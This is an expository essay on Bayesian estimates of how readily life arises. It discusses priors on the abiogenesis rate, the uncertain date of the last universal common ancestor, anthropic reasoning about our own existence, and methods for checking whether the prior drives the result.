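This prior gives values of f below x a probability of (2/π) arcsin(√x). For x equal to one in a million, that is (2/π) arcsin(0.001), or about 0.06%. Before seeing any data, someone with this prior is 99.94% sure that life would arise in more than one rerun in a million. If every star has one Earth-like planet, a rate of one in a million already means about 100,000 inhabited planets in our galaxy.

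The prior gives even less probability to rarer cases. At a rate of 10⁻¹¹ per Gyr, life arises roughly once per galaxy and f is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The prior gives rates that low or lower a probability of one in 200,000. If the threshold is instead the rate at which life arises only once in the observable universe, the probability is about one in 70 billion. By contrast, a log-uniform prior from 10⁻²² to 1,000 per Gyr gives a 61% probability to values of f below one in a million.

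Fairness in Kipping's sense does not prevent this because it only requires the prior to be balanced around f = 1/2. That is a natural dividing line for a coin, but in the debate about life elsewhere, someone who thinks life would arise in a tenth of reruns is an extreme optimist, even though f = 0.1 is on the pessimistic side of the line. Symmetry in f also makes a success rate of one in a million exactly as improbable as a failure rate of one in a million, and it's hard to see why ignorance of chemistry should imply that.

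The Jeffreys prior also fits poorly with comparing only the extremes. Kipping justifies this comparison by arguing that life is likely to be either very rare or very common, since nature would have to be finely tuned for f to be near one-half. But the Jeffreys prior gives an 87% probability to values of f between 1% and 99%. The next table combines this prior with Kipping's likelihood, using the LUCA date and slow evolution of intelligence.

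| Fraction of reruns in which life arises | Probability before the data | Probability after the data |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 6% | 4% |
| 1% to 50% | 44% | 32% |
| 50% to 99% | 44% | 49% |
| Above 99% | 6% | 15% |

Under Kipping's preferred prior, the data raise the odds that life arises in more than half of reruns from even to about 1.8 to 1, a much smaller change than a factor of 13 suggests. The likelihood comes close to 13 times its value at the slow extreme only if the average wait is well below t′ (204 million years). Life can arise in 99% of reruns with an average wait of more than a billion years, and at that rate the record is only 2.7 times as probable as at the slow extreme. The prior makes the fast hypothesis, as the Bayes factor defines it, nearly impossible. It gives average waits shorter than 204 million years a probability of one in 700,000, and the data raise that only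 to about one in 100,000.

At the slow end, the data lower the probability that f is below one in a million from 0.06% to about 0.04%. Under the log-uniform prior with the bounds given above, the same likelihood lowers it from 61% to 28%. Both analysts accept the Bayes factor of 13, but their posterior probabilities that life is that rare differ by a factor of more than 600.

### How secure is the date of the last common ancestor?

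The factor of 13 also depends on when LUCA lived, and it exceeds 10 only if LUCA lived before about 4.14 billion years ago. In *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024) inferred the date of 4.2 billion years ago from protein sequences. Their method, called a molecular clock, uses the differences between related sequences to estimate how long ago they diverged, with fossils and other geological evidence to convert those differences into years.

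The oldest point in a family tree is the hardest to date, because nothing calibrates the branch leading to it. Moody and colleagues therefore used five pairs of genes that had already duplicated before LUCA. In a tree of such a pair, the oldest point is the duplication, and LUCA appears twice, once for each copy. Both copies trace the same splits between species, so the team could use each piece of geological evidence twice.

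One clock model gave 95% limits of 4.09 and 4.32 billion years, and the other gave 4.18 and 4.33. Kipping reports a 68% interval of 9.9 to 18.4 for the Bayes factor. Applying Kipping's formula to the full span of both models' 95% limits, 4.09 to 4.33 billion years, gives Bayes factors of 8.4 to 36. Moody and colleagues also give a composite range of 3.94 to 4.52 billion years. The late end of that range gives a Bayes factor of 5.7, but the early end comes before the first oceans, so the formula doesn't apply there.

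Researchers still use 4.2 billion years as LUCA's age, as in *A Hadean timeline for the emergence of the RNA World*, from September 2026. In *Inferring ancestral age and metabolic traits*, Teng and Zhang (2025) called this the most precise estimate so far, but warned that few genes duplicated before LUCA, that these may not all have passed strictly from parent to offspring since then, and that geological evidence from the period is scarce.

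Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025) raise a more direct challenge in *Reduced Amino Acid Substitution Matrices Find Traces of Ancient Coding Alphabets*. All organisms now build proteins from the same 20 standard amino acids, but early life probably used fewer. The researchers argue that standard clocks ignore this, which makes a burst of change look like a long stretch of time. In simulations, the error made trees 21% too old on average. When they dropped the requirement that the oldest proteins be younger than Earth, a standard clock put the origin of life at least 3 billion years before the planet formed.

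Their correction to real proteins was much smaller. It brought the start of the tree up to 3.7% closer to Earth's age in four cases and moved it further away in two. They took LUCA's age as an input, so they didn't estimate a new date for it. But making LUCA even 3% younger would lower Kipping's factor from 13 to 8.

Researchers also disagree about what LUCA was. *Life on Earth may have emerged not once, but twice* (Pappas, 2026) reports on a study from William Martin's group, which argues that LUCA was a cluster of genes and enzymes in the rock of a hydrothermal vent and could not live independently. If so, a date for LUCA would not show that free-living cells existed by then, and t′ for such cells could be longer. Martin also thinks genetic methods can mislead over 4 billion years. The astrobiologist Betül Kaçar, who was not involved in the study, cautioned that the last common ancestor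 is not the same as the origin of life.

Other molecular clocks give a wide range of dates. *The evolution and spread of sulfur cycling enzymes reflect the redox state* (2023) dates LUCA to about 4.48, 4.05 or 3.93 billion years ago, depending on the clock model. The 4.05 and 3.93 dates imply Bayes factors of 7.5 and 5.6. With looser calibrations, the same clocks made LUCA older than Earth.

*ATP synthase evolution on a cross-braced dated tree of life* (2023) also used duplicated genes and found an average age of 4.46 billion years, with an interval that ran up against the maximum age the analysts had allowed. It identifies the choice of maximum as an important reason why studies disagree. In *Abiotic sources of fixed nitrogen sustained early ecosystems* (June 2026), the analysts set a uniform prior on LUCA's age from 3.5 to 4.4 billion years, and their molecular clock estimates were 4.38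 to 4.39 billion. Kipping's formula would turn those dates into Bayes factors of about 110 to 190, but the dates' closeness to the upper limit suggests that the limit largely determined them. Kipping's factor needs no prior on the rate of abiogenesis, but it depends, through t′, on the prior that biologists set on the age of the tree of life.

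## Does our own existence count as data?

Anyone who uses the date of the last common ancestor as evidence about λ must exist to do so. Every likelihood so far has required a choice to treat this fact as data or as background. Carter and Brewer both treated it as background. Treating it as data instead changes the likelihood, and with only one planet as evidence, the change can matter about as much as an observation.

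### Three facts and the factor each contributes

Brewer and colleagues derive a likelihood that includes the reasoner's existence. They imagine a reasoner called Alice and ask for the probability that someone with exactly her memories exists somewhere in the universe and that a random draw from all observers picks her. The draw is hypothetical and represents the idea that, before consulting her memories, Alice has no reason to expect to be one observer rather than another.

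Suppose the universe contains M observers, and each has a tiny chance ε of having Alice's memories. The probability that she exists is about εM. If she exists, a random draw from all M observers picks her with probability 1/M. The product of these probabilities is ε if there is at least one observer and zero otherwise, so Alice learns from her existence only that M is not zero.

Now suppose there are N habitable planets, and that life can begin on each of them at rate λ during a window of length T. On Alice's planet life began at time t, and the planet's present age is t_now. The likelihood is then proportional to

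(1 − e^(−NλT)) × [(1 − e^(−λt_now)) / (1 − e^(−λT))] × [λe^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λt_now))].

The table uses t = 0.5, t_now = 4.5 and T = 10 billion years. The last column compares the best-supported rate, about 2 per billion years, with a very slow one.

| Fact | Factor | Meaning | Advantage of a fast rate over a slow one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone exists | 1 − e^(−NλT) | Probability that life arises on at least one planet | None, unless the slow rate is near or below 1/(NT) |
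| Observers are here now | (1 − e^(−λt_now)) / (1 − e^(−λT)) | Share of planets with life on which it began before the present age | 2.2 |
| Life began at t | λe^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λt_now)) | Density of the actual date among those planets | 3.3 |

The present date favours fast rates because a slow process would spread its successes evenly over the 10 billion years, so most of them would still lie in the future. Brewer's 2008 likelihood contains only the factor for the date of life's origin, so it favours a fast rate by a factor of at most 3.3. Kipping's likelihood, simplified to one rate, also contains the factor for the present date, so it favours a fast rate by a factor of at most 7.4.

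Brewer and colleagues regard both formulas as correct. Each treats some of the facts as data and leaves the others to the prior, so the two formulas need different priors. If a log-uniform prior describes Alice's beliefs before she considers the present date, then her prior should already favour fast rates over slow ones by a factor of 2.2 by the time she applies the 2008 formula. If she uses a density of 1/λ with both formulas, she is claiming ignorance at two different stages of her knowledge. The rules for constructing uninformative priors don't specify at which stage a person should count as ignorant.

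Our existence can have a larger effect than either date. At rates well below 1/(NT), it multiplies the likelihood by about NλT, which is proportional to λ. An observed event in a Poisson process contributes the same factor of λ. Counting our existence as data therefore has the same effect as adding one event to the record, but only at rates so low that life would probably have arisen nowhere.

### How existence replaces the lower bound

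Under a log-uniform prior, the earlier likelihoods for the origin of life gave a proper posterior only with a hand-picked lower bound on the rate. The existence factor makes the likelihood fall to zero at rates below about 1/(NT), so the posterior is proper without that bound. No upper bound is needed either, because the exact date makes very fast rates improbable.

To find the probability that λ is below 0.01 per Gyr, we can again compare areas under the likelihood plotted against the natural logarithm of λ. At that rate, life would arise on about one habitable planet in ten. Between the cut-off and 0.01, the likelihood is close to 1/T, or 0.1, so the area below 0.01 is

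0.1 × (ln(0.1N) + 0.62).

The 0.62 corrects for the gradual fall at the cut-off and a slight rise near 0.01. The area above 0.01 is 2.22 for any large N. With a million planets, the area below 0.01 is 1.21, so the probability of a value below 0.01 is 1.21/3.43, or 35%.

| Number of habitable planets, N | Cut-off 1/(NT), per Gyr | Probability that λ < 0.01 | 95% lower limit on λ, per Gyr |
|---|---|---|---|
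| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 35% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10¹¹ | 10⁻¹² | 52% | 6 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10²² | 10⁻²³ | 69% | 2 × 10⁻²² |

Brewer and colleagues use a million planets for illustration and expect the true number to be larger. The other rows correspond roughly to one habitable planet per star in our galaxy and in the observable universe. More planets make a slow rate more probable, because someone would probably exist somewhere even if life almost never started.

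This improves on a bound chosen by hand, such as Spiegel and Turner's 10⁻²² per Gyr, because the limit now follows from the probability of the evidence. But the number of planets, N, now sets the limit, and N includes planets too far away to observe. Every tenfold increase in N adds 0.23 to the area below 0.01 and nothing to the area above. In an infinite universe, someone would exist at any rate above zero, so the existence factor would always be 1 and the posterior would be improper again.

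The derivation also assumes that every planet with life produces the same number of observers, regardless of when life began, which Brewer and colleagues concede may be unrealistic. If only one inhabited planet in a million produces observers, the cut-off for 10²² planets is the same as it would otherwise be for 10¹⁶, and the probability of a slow rate falls from 69% to 61%.

The existence factor does not settle which prior to use. Under a uniform prior on λ, the same likelihood gives a probability of about 0.03% that λ is below 0.01, for all three values of N. The inverse-uniform prior still gives an improper posterior, as it did after one event at a known time.

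Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, found the same pattern using only the existence of life as evidence, without any dates. They estimated the chance p that life arises on a habitable planet in our galaxy, using a likelihood of 1 − (1 − p)^N and a minimum p of 10⁻¹⁵. The table gives their 95% lower limits on p.

| Evidence | Uniform prior | Log-uniform prior | Inverse-uniform prior |
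|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.049 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Life exists, 10 habitable planets | 0.11 | 0.015 | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Life exists, 10⁷ habitable planets | 0.049 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Only the limit under the log-uniform prior moves far from its starting point. It settles near 1/N, where N is the number of habitable planets in the galaxy, so the fewer such planets there are, the more reason there is to think that life starts easily on them. Under the inverse-uniform prior, the limit stays close to the smallest value the analysts allowed.

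### Conditioning on everything one remembers

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposed instead that people should condition on all their evidence, including every memory, but only in the form "someone with these memories exists". "Non-indexical" means leaving out the further fact that they are that someone. In the terms used above, this keeps the probability that Alice exists and drops the random draw.

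Neal meant his proposal to replace two assumptions common in this field. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, you treat your existence as evidence that there are many observers. Neal shows that adopting both usually gives the same results as his method, which does not require choosing a reference class.

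Without the draw, the number of observers no longer cancels. The probability that Alice exists is proportional to the number of planets on which someone like her could arise, so the likelihood becomes proportional to λe^(−λt), which is the likelihood of a single timed event with no correction for selection. Under a log-uniform prior, the probability that λ is below 0.01 per Gyr is then 0.5%, compared with 35% to 69% when the calculation includes the draw.

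Brewer and colleagues show that Alice can reach a confident conclusion about how common life is from her existence alone, without any dates or observations of the sky. Let θ be the chance of life at a suitable site and φ the chance that life there leads to observers. Alice's existence multiplies the prior by θφ. If both chances have log-uniform priors, this factor cancels the 1/θ and 1/φ and leaves a uniform distribution for each. Alice is therefore 99.9% sure that θ is above 0.001, which would mean that our galaxy almost certainly has a large number of planets with life.

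They reject the method because they find this conclusion unreasonable. It resembles the Presumptuous Philosopher, a standard objection to the self-indication assumption. In that thought experiment, ordinary evidence equally supports two cosmological theories, one implying ten trillion intelligent species and the other ten. The philosopher holds that the first theory is a trillion times more probable. Almost no experiment could change the philosopher's mind, since the chance of a botched experiment is far greater than one in a trillion.

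### Neal's defence

Neal begins with an ordinary case in which you take part in an experiment. It has between 1 and 20 subjects, and beforehand you considered each number equally probable. His method gives a probability of n/210 that there are n subjects, which is 0.5% for one subject and 9.5% for twenty. Standard reasoning gives the same result, because a larger experiment was more likely to recruit you.

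He then tests the method on imaginary companions. Suppose one theory says that Earth-like planets can form only in a zone containing a tenth of the stars, and another says they can form anywhere. Suppose also that, under both theories, intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of every star. If the beings in the Sun discover humans when nobody yet knows whether the Sun is in the special zone, they should count the discovery as ten-to-one evidence that planets can form anywhere. Once they have talked with us, we have the same information, so it would be odd for us to disagree. A companion of this kind would likewise treat life on Earth as ordinary evidence of a high λ.

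Neal admits this test is not decisive. Humans and star-beings who use only the self-sampling assumption will also agree, as long as their reference class includes all observers. But their answer depends on how many star-beings there are, which seems irrelevant to whether planets are common.

The same difficulty affects the likelihood with the random draw. If a vast number of observers exist whatever λ is, the total M hardly changes with λ. The chance of drawing Alice is then nearly constant, and the likelihood becomes Neal's λe^(−λt). Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class does not matter if the class is large enough, though they leave a formal proof to later work. Their argument works for proportions, such as the Welsh share of the British population, but fails for λ if a wider class adds observers whose numbers do not depend on λ.

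Neal would not endorse the figure of 99.9% either, because Alice also remembers never having met extraterrestrials. If intelligent species were common, one of them would probably have settled on Earth or made itself known. Let c be the number of species that would have done so by now if every site had produced one. In Neal's model, the probability that none has is e^(−cθφ), and the likelihood becomes θφe^(−cθφ), which peaks when the expected number of such species is one. With the same log-uniform priors as before, the probability that θ exceeds 0.001 is

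ln(1000) / (ln c + 0.58).

This is 27% if c is 10¹¹ and 48% if c is a million. A large θ is now plausible only if φ is small, so Alice cannot be confident that life is common.

The defence is weaker when theories differ in the size of the universe instead of the density of observers. No companion could support a trillion-to-one preference for the larger universe, and Neal accepts that most people find such a preference unreasonable. He replies that nobody has a sound basis for assigning prior probabilities to universes of different sizes, so the case is too unclear to refute the method.

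The forum post *Anthropics* also objects that beliefs under this method can drift in a predictable direction. Suppose the universe contains either one or a hundred identical copies of you, with equal probability. While the copies are identical, someone with your memories certainly exists in both cases, so the odds are even. Every copy then tosses a coin ten times. The chance that someone gets your exact sequence is about 0.1% with one copy and 9% with a hundred, so the odds shift to about 95 to 1 in favour of a hundred. You could have predicted this shift before the first toss, because it happens whatever sequence you get. Neal limits his method to universes in which exact duplicates are improbable, which excludes this case but also infinite universes.

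### Whitmire's argument from old evidence

Whitmire (2022), in *Abiogenesis*, challenged Carter's argument more directly. Carter gave life on Earth a probability of 1 under every hypothesis, but by the same logic every known fact has a probability of 1, so no known fact could support any theory. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. If a coin has landed heads three times, we judge whether it is fair by using the probabilities of three heads from before the tosses, which are 1/8 for a fair coin and 1 for a coin with two heads, rather than treating the result as certain in both cases. With equal priors, the probability that the coin is fair is 1/9.

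Whitmire applies the same rule to Earth as it was before life began. If abiogenesis is typically much faster than a planet's habitable lifetime, the probability that Earth would develop life was close to 1. If it is typically much slower, the probability was some ε below 1/10. With equal priors, the probability of a fast process is

1/(1 + ε),

which is the source of the 2025 paper's lower limit of 0.91. The 2022 version had put ε into the prior instead, giving a fast origin a prior probability of about 1 and a slow one a prior probability of ε. Its conclusion that abiogenesis is almost certainly fast was therefore already in the prior. The 2025 paper corrects this.

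The reply is that life on Earth is uninformative because of selection, not because the evidence is old. Someone who tosses a coin sees the result whether it is heads or tails, but nobody could have found themselves on an Earth without life. Balbi and Lingam illustrate the difference with an urn of red and white balls in unknown proportions. If someone draws one ball at random and it is white, white balls are probably common. But if you sleep through the draws and someone wakes you only when the first white ball appears, you will see a white ball whether most of the balls are white or only one is.

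This is still true if you consider the probabilities before any ball was drawn. The probability that you would wake to a white ball was 1, as long as the urn held at least one and the draws continued. The probability that the first ball would be white did depend on the proportion of white balls, but you don't know that yours was the first. Likewise, Whitmire's likelihood is the probability that a particular planet, chosen before life began, would develop life, but nobody chose Earth in advance, and we consider it because we live here.

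Whitmire also uses an analogy with conception. Suppose a couple's chance of conceiving is 85% a year without contraception and 1% with it. If both cases were equally probable beforehand, your existence makes it 99% probable that your parents did not use contraception. This seems right because contraception varies from couple to couple, so people whose parents used none outnumber the rest. In Whitmire's model, however, abiogenesis is either fast on all Earth-like planets or slow on all of them. The 2025 paper therefore adds a version in which conception is easy or hard for everyone, and it gives 0.91 again. But in that version anyone asking the question would exist under either hypothesis, so the original intuition supports this result much less.

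Accepting the argument would also commit one to far stronger conclusions than 0.91, because 1/10 is only an upper limit on ε. If abiogenesis takes a trillion habitable lifetimes on average, ε is about one in a trillion, and life on Earth would count a trillion to one against that hypothesis. The Presumptuous Philosopher had the same certainty. Someone who accepts it needs a defence like Neal's, because the point about old evidence does not provide one.

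In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, Baak and Snoek (2026) accept Whitmire's premise but reach a much weaker conclusion because they describe the evidence more weakly. They estimate n, the expected number of communicating civilisations in the observable universe, from the fact that there is at least one. The probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−n), which has the same form as Brewer and colleagues' existence factor. This gives n > 0.051 with 95% confidence. If there are 10²² habitable planets, the chance per planet could therefore be as low as 5 × 10⁻²⁴.

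## How can an analyst tell that the prior is deciding the answer?

A credible limit looks the same whether the data or the prior produced it. Lineweaver and Davis could have found that their 13% came mostly from a uniform prior by recomputing it without the data. Statisticians call it prior dominance when the posterior mostly repeats the prior, so that changing the prior changes the conclusion. An analyst can check for this with a sensitivity analysis, recomputing the result under different assumptions to see how much it changes. There are several ways to do this, and each can miss a problem that another would catch.

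### Plotting the prior with the posterior

The simplest check is to draw the prior and posterior on the same axes for several priors, but the type of curve matters. Spiegel and Turner plotted densities and also cumulative curves, which give the probability that λ is below each value. In the density plot, the data seem to affect all three priors similarly, with a jump of roughly a factor of ten near λ = 0.5 per Gyr. The cumulative curves show that the data substantially changed only the log-uniform prior.

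The density plot misleads because of how Bayes's theorem works. Dividing the posterior density by the prior density gives

p(λ | D) / p(λ) = L(λ) / m,

where L(λ) is the likelihood and m is its average under the prior. Since m is a constant, this ratio has the same shape for every prior. With Spiegel and Turner's optimistic figures, it always rises by a factor of 15 from the slow end to the fast end, even if the prior has almost no probability at one of those ends. The table shows the ratio for their three priors, along with the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves.

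| Prior | Posterior density ÷ prior density, slow rates | Posterior density ÷ prior density, fast rates | Largest gap between cumulative curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.067 | 1.0 | 0.5 percentage points |
| Log-uniform | 0.15 | 2.2 | 44 percentage points |
| Inverse-uniform | 0.98 | 15 | 1.1 percentage points |

A gap of about one percentage point between the prior and posterior probabilities means that the data barely changed the analyst's belief. That is fine if the prior summarises good earlier evidence, but there is no such evidence for abiogenesis.

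The prior can still be deciding the answer when the gap between prior and posterior is large. Under the log-uniform prior, the probability moved by 44 points, but the result for slow rates still depends on where the analyst cut off the prior.

### Moving the bounds

An analyst who has cut off a prior to make it proper should move the cut-offs and see which results change. Under the log-uniform prior on the rate of abiogenesis, lowering the prior's lower bound barely changed the posterior median, but the 95% lower limit fell almost as far as the bound did.

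Under this prior, the lower limit follows the bound much more closely than the median does. If the likelihood is scaled to 1 on its fast flat part, it is 1/15 on its slow flat part, so lowering the bound by one unit of ln λ adds 1/15 to the total area. The lower limit must then drop by 0.95 units to keep 5% of the area below it. A tenfold reduction in the bound therefore divides the limit by 10^0.95, or about 9. The median lies on the fast flat part and drops by only 1/30 of a unit, so the same reduction divides it by 1.08.

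An analyst can therefore report the median with a warning, but should not report the lower limit as a finding, because that limit is the bound in another form.

Moving a prior's bounds to see whether the estimate changes can't detect a problem in a prior that has no bounds. Kipping's Jeffreys prior on f would pass this check automatically, although it nearly rules out very rare life before any data arrive. The check also doesn't test the prior's shape between the bounds.

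### Taking the likelihood to its limits

Before choosing a prior, an analyst can also check how the likelihood behaves as the rate λ goes to zero and to infinity. If it approaches a positive constant at either end, it is nearly flat there, so the relative posterior probabilities of those rates depend almost entirely on the prior.

For the origin of life, the likelihood is flat at high rates because the geological record gives only a latest date for life's beginning, and it is flat at low rates because observers exist only where life began early enough for them to evolve.

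The likelihood still flattens out at the slow end when the model includes more steps. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, considered a chain of n transitions that must all finish within a planet's habitable lifetime T. They proved that as the average waits go to infinity, the likelihood of the observed dates approaches n!/Tⁿ, because very slow steps that do finish in time are equally likely to fall at any dates in the right order. With n = 1 this is 1/T, the level at which Brewer's likelihood flattens out.

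This is the only check that a badly chosen prior can't distort, but it detects a flat likelihood, not a weakly informative one. The likelihood of a single timed event has no flat part, but it declines so gradually toward slow rates that the inverse-uniform prior still gives an improper posterior. With two unknowns, a likelihood can also be flat along a curve. In Neal's model, life arises at a site with chance θ and leads to observers with chance φ, and the data constrain only the product θφ. An analyst who checked θ while holding φ fixed would wrongly conclude that the data determine θ.

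### Working backwards from a conclusion

Bayes's theorem also runs in reverse. Someone who knows the Bayes factor and the conclusion can solve for the prior odds that would be needed:

prior odds = posterior odds / Bayes factor.

In 1950 the statistician I. J. Good proposed working backwards from an imagined result to the prior, calling this the device of imaginary results. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) repeats his example about extra-sensory perception. If a person guesses n random digits in a row correctly, the Bayes factor in favour of extra-sensory perception is 10ⁿ. Someone who would still think it less likely than not after 20 correct guesses must have started with odds below 10⁻²⁰. Many people who could not state their prior odds could say how many correct guesses would change their mind.

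The same calculation can be applied to the early start of life, which on the optimistic figures favours very fast rates over very slow ones by a factor of 15. Ending up 95% sure of a fast rate, which is odds of 19 to 1, requires prior odds of 19 to 15, or a prior probability of 56%. Ending up 95% sure of a slow rate requires prior odds of 285 to 1 for a slow rate, or 99.6%. Neither prior is absurd, so the data do not rule out either conclusion.

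The method also works on the bounds of a prior. Suppose an analyst uses a log-uniform prior with an upper bound of 1,000 per Gyr and wants to be 95% sure that λ is above 1 per Gyr. The lower bound would then have to be about 0.055 per Gyr, which means ruling out, before seeing any data, that life takes more than 18 billion years on average to start. I know of no chemical argument for that limit.

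When the data are strong, the prior needed to change the conclusion can be hard to defend. Held and colleagues analyse seven trials of corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients. In the combined results, the odds of death with the drugs were 0.66 times the odds without them, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.82. For the posterior interval to include no effect, someone with a normal prior centred on no effect would have to be 95% sure beforehand that the odds ratio was between about 0.88 and 1.14. A doctor can judge whether earlier evidence supports that much scepticism.

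Some statisticians object that solving for the prior invites cheating, since an analyst can choose a prior to get the posterior they want. Held and colleagues report the reply that the method does not inevitably lead to cheating. An analyst can fairly check the required prior against the evidence, but adopting it because it gives the desired answer would be circular.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used this approach to test their own result. They considered up to four transitions: the origin of life, of complex cells, of sexual reproduction and of intelligence. They used a log-uniform prior from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁰ Gyr for the average wait before each one. In their model with life, complex cells and intelligence, the prior gave a 27% probability that an Earth-like planet has more than a 1% chance of completing the sequence in time. The dates of these transitions on Earth reduced that probability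 to 0.2%.

They acknowledged that the upper bound of 10¹⁰ Gyr was arbitrary and that only the prior determines how much weight extremely long waits get. So they calculated how low the bound would have to be to weaken the conclusion.

| Number of transitions | Upper bound at which a chance above 1% has 10% probability | Upper bound at which a chance above 1% has 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63,000 Gyr | 63 Gyr |
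| 3 | 250 Gyr | 16 Gyr |
| 4 | 63 Gyr | 10 Gyr |

With three transitions, the statement "the chance is probably below 1%" holds for any upper bound above 16 Gyr, about three times Earth's habitable lifetime of 5.2 Gyr. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider bounds as low as 16 Gyr unrealistic, because some transitions may have needed a rare combination among an enormous number of possibilities.

The paper's more dramatic figures are less robust to a change of prior. The same three-step model gives a 94% probability that the chance is below 10⁻¹². But three slow steps, each with an average wait of β, all finish within T with a chance of about T³/(6β³). If the prior caps each average wait at 1,000 Gyr, this chance is never below about 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the probability of a value below 10⁻¹² becomes zero. The claim that intelligence is rare is robust to the bound, but the claim that we are alone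 in the observable universe is not.

They also varied the model to allow for the possibility that oxygen was too scarce for complex life until about 0.8 billion years ago, and that the later transitions happened quickly once they could. More than 60% of the posterior still fell on chances below 10⁻¹², under the original bound. When they allowed abiogenesis to have taken anywhere from no time to 900 million years, the posterior was consistent with life being common or rare, as Spiegel and Turner had found, but intelligence still looked rare. Adopting the self-indication assumption did overturn the result.

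### Contaminating the prior

The checks so far compare a handful of priors that someone thought of. Robust Bayesian analysis instead considers every prior in a neighbourhood of the one the analyst chose. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, traces to Good the idea that vague prior information can only be expressed by a class of distributions. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, used the class

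π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq.

Here π₀ is the base prior, q (the contamination) is any other distribution, and ε is the amount of error in π₀ that the analyst thinks possible. With ε = 0.1, the analyst keeps 90% of the weight on the base prior and allows the other 10% to be placed anywhere, however unfavorable.

The opponent's best move is easy to find. Let A be the claim of interest, such as "λ is below 1 per Gyr", and let p₀ be its posterior probability under the base prior, with m₀ the average likelihood under that prior. As *Model selection and sensitivity analysis for sequence pattern models* (2008) sets out, the posterior under the contaminated prior is a weighted average of the two separate posteriors, and the weights depend on how well each prior predicted the data. Written out for the claim A,

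P(A | D) = [(1 − ε)m₀p₀ + ε∫_A L(λ)q(λ)dλ] / [(1 − ε)m₀ + ε∫ L(λ)q(λ)dλ].

Any contamination inside A adds the same amount to the top and the bottom of this fraction, which raises it, since it is below 1. Contamination outside A adds only to the bottom, which lowers it. To make A as probable as possible, the opponent therefore puts all of q at the point in A where the likelihood is highest. Calling that likelihood L_A, and the highest likelihood outside A L_B, the bounds are

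upper bound = [(1 − ε)m₀p₀ + εL_A] / [(1 − ε)m₀ + εL_A],

lower bound = (1 − ε)m₀p₀ / [(1 − ε)m₀ + εL_B].

For the log-uniform prior from 0.001 to 1,000 per Gyr and the optimistic figures, m₀ is 0.453 and p₀ is 0.091. The maximum likelihood is 0.191 for rates below 1 per Gyr, reached just below that rate, and 1 for faster rates. With ε = 0.1, the upper bound is (0.037 + 0.019)/(0.408 + 0.019), or 13%, and the lower bound is 0.037/0.508, or 7%. The next table shows the same calculation for all three priors.

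| Base prior | P(λ < 1), no contamination | Range for ε = 0.1 | Range for ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.01% | 0.01% to 2.1% | 0.006% to 16% |
| Log-uniform | 9.1% | 7.3% to 13% | 2.8% to 36% |
| Inverse-uniform | 99.4% | 38% to 99.5% | 6% to 99.8% |

The inverse-uniform prior is by far the most fragile. It puts most of its weight on slow rates, under which an early start is improbable, so its average likelihood is only 0.068. If a contamination at fast rates replaces 10% of the prior, it predicts the data 15 times better than the rest and makes up 62% of the posterior. An analyst can therefore be nearly certain that life starts slowly only if they are nearly certain of the prior.

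The log-uniform range of 7% to 13% depends on ε being small. Extending the prior's lower bound to 10⁻²² per Gyr raised the probability of a slow rate to 38%, far outside this range. The extended prior covers 25 orders of magnitude and the original covers six of them, so the extended prior is a mixture of the original and a prior on slower rates, with ε = 0.76. An ε of 0.1 is therefore too small for an analyst who can't say where the lower bound belongs.

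The range also depends on the claim being tested. The base prior gives no probability to rates below 0.001 per Gyr, but the posterior probability of such rates can reach 1.6% with ε = 0.1 and 5% with ε = 0.26. Once it reaches 5%, the opponent can make the 95% lower limit on λ as low as they like, because the likelihood is the same at 10⁻⁴ as at 10⁻²².

One can object that no real opponent would put 10% of a prior on a single value of λ. If the contamination must be log-uniform between 0.1 and 1 per Gyr, the upper bound in the log-uniform case falls from 13.2% to 11.5%. Sivaganesan and Berger restricted contaminations to distributions with a single peak, and Sivaganesan also required the contaminated prior to have the same peak as the original. His examples use ε = 0.1. For a child who scores 115 on an intelligence test, with the same prior and measurement error as in Albert's example, the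 probability that the true score is above 100 stays between 0.89 and 0.91.

Another of his examples has a normal prior centred on zero with variance 2 and one measurement with variance 1. When the measurement is 1, the probability of the original 95% region stays between 94.5% and 95.1%. When it is 3, the probability can be anywhere from 86% to 96%. The same small error in the prior matters more when the measurement is unlikely under that prior.

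A class of priors can also be too broad to be useful. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) studies classes of models that match any finite number of features of the true distribution, or come as close to it as desired by standard measures of distance. It proves that the worst model in such a class can still make the largest possible prediction error after any amount of data measured at finite precision. With such a class, every analysis would look fragile, including good ones, so the check is informative only if the class leaves out priors that nobody would defend.

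### Raising the prior to a power

*Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) distinguishes global methods, which find the full range of a result over a class of priors, from local ones, which measure how fast the result changes when the prior changes slightly. Power-scaling is a local method. In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2023), Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues raise the prior to a power α close to 1, recompute the posterior, and then do the same with the likelihood. A power above 1 strengthens that component, and a power below 1 weakens it. For the likelihood, α = 2 is like observing the same data twice.

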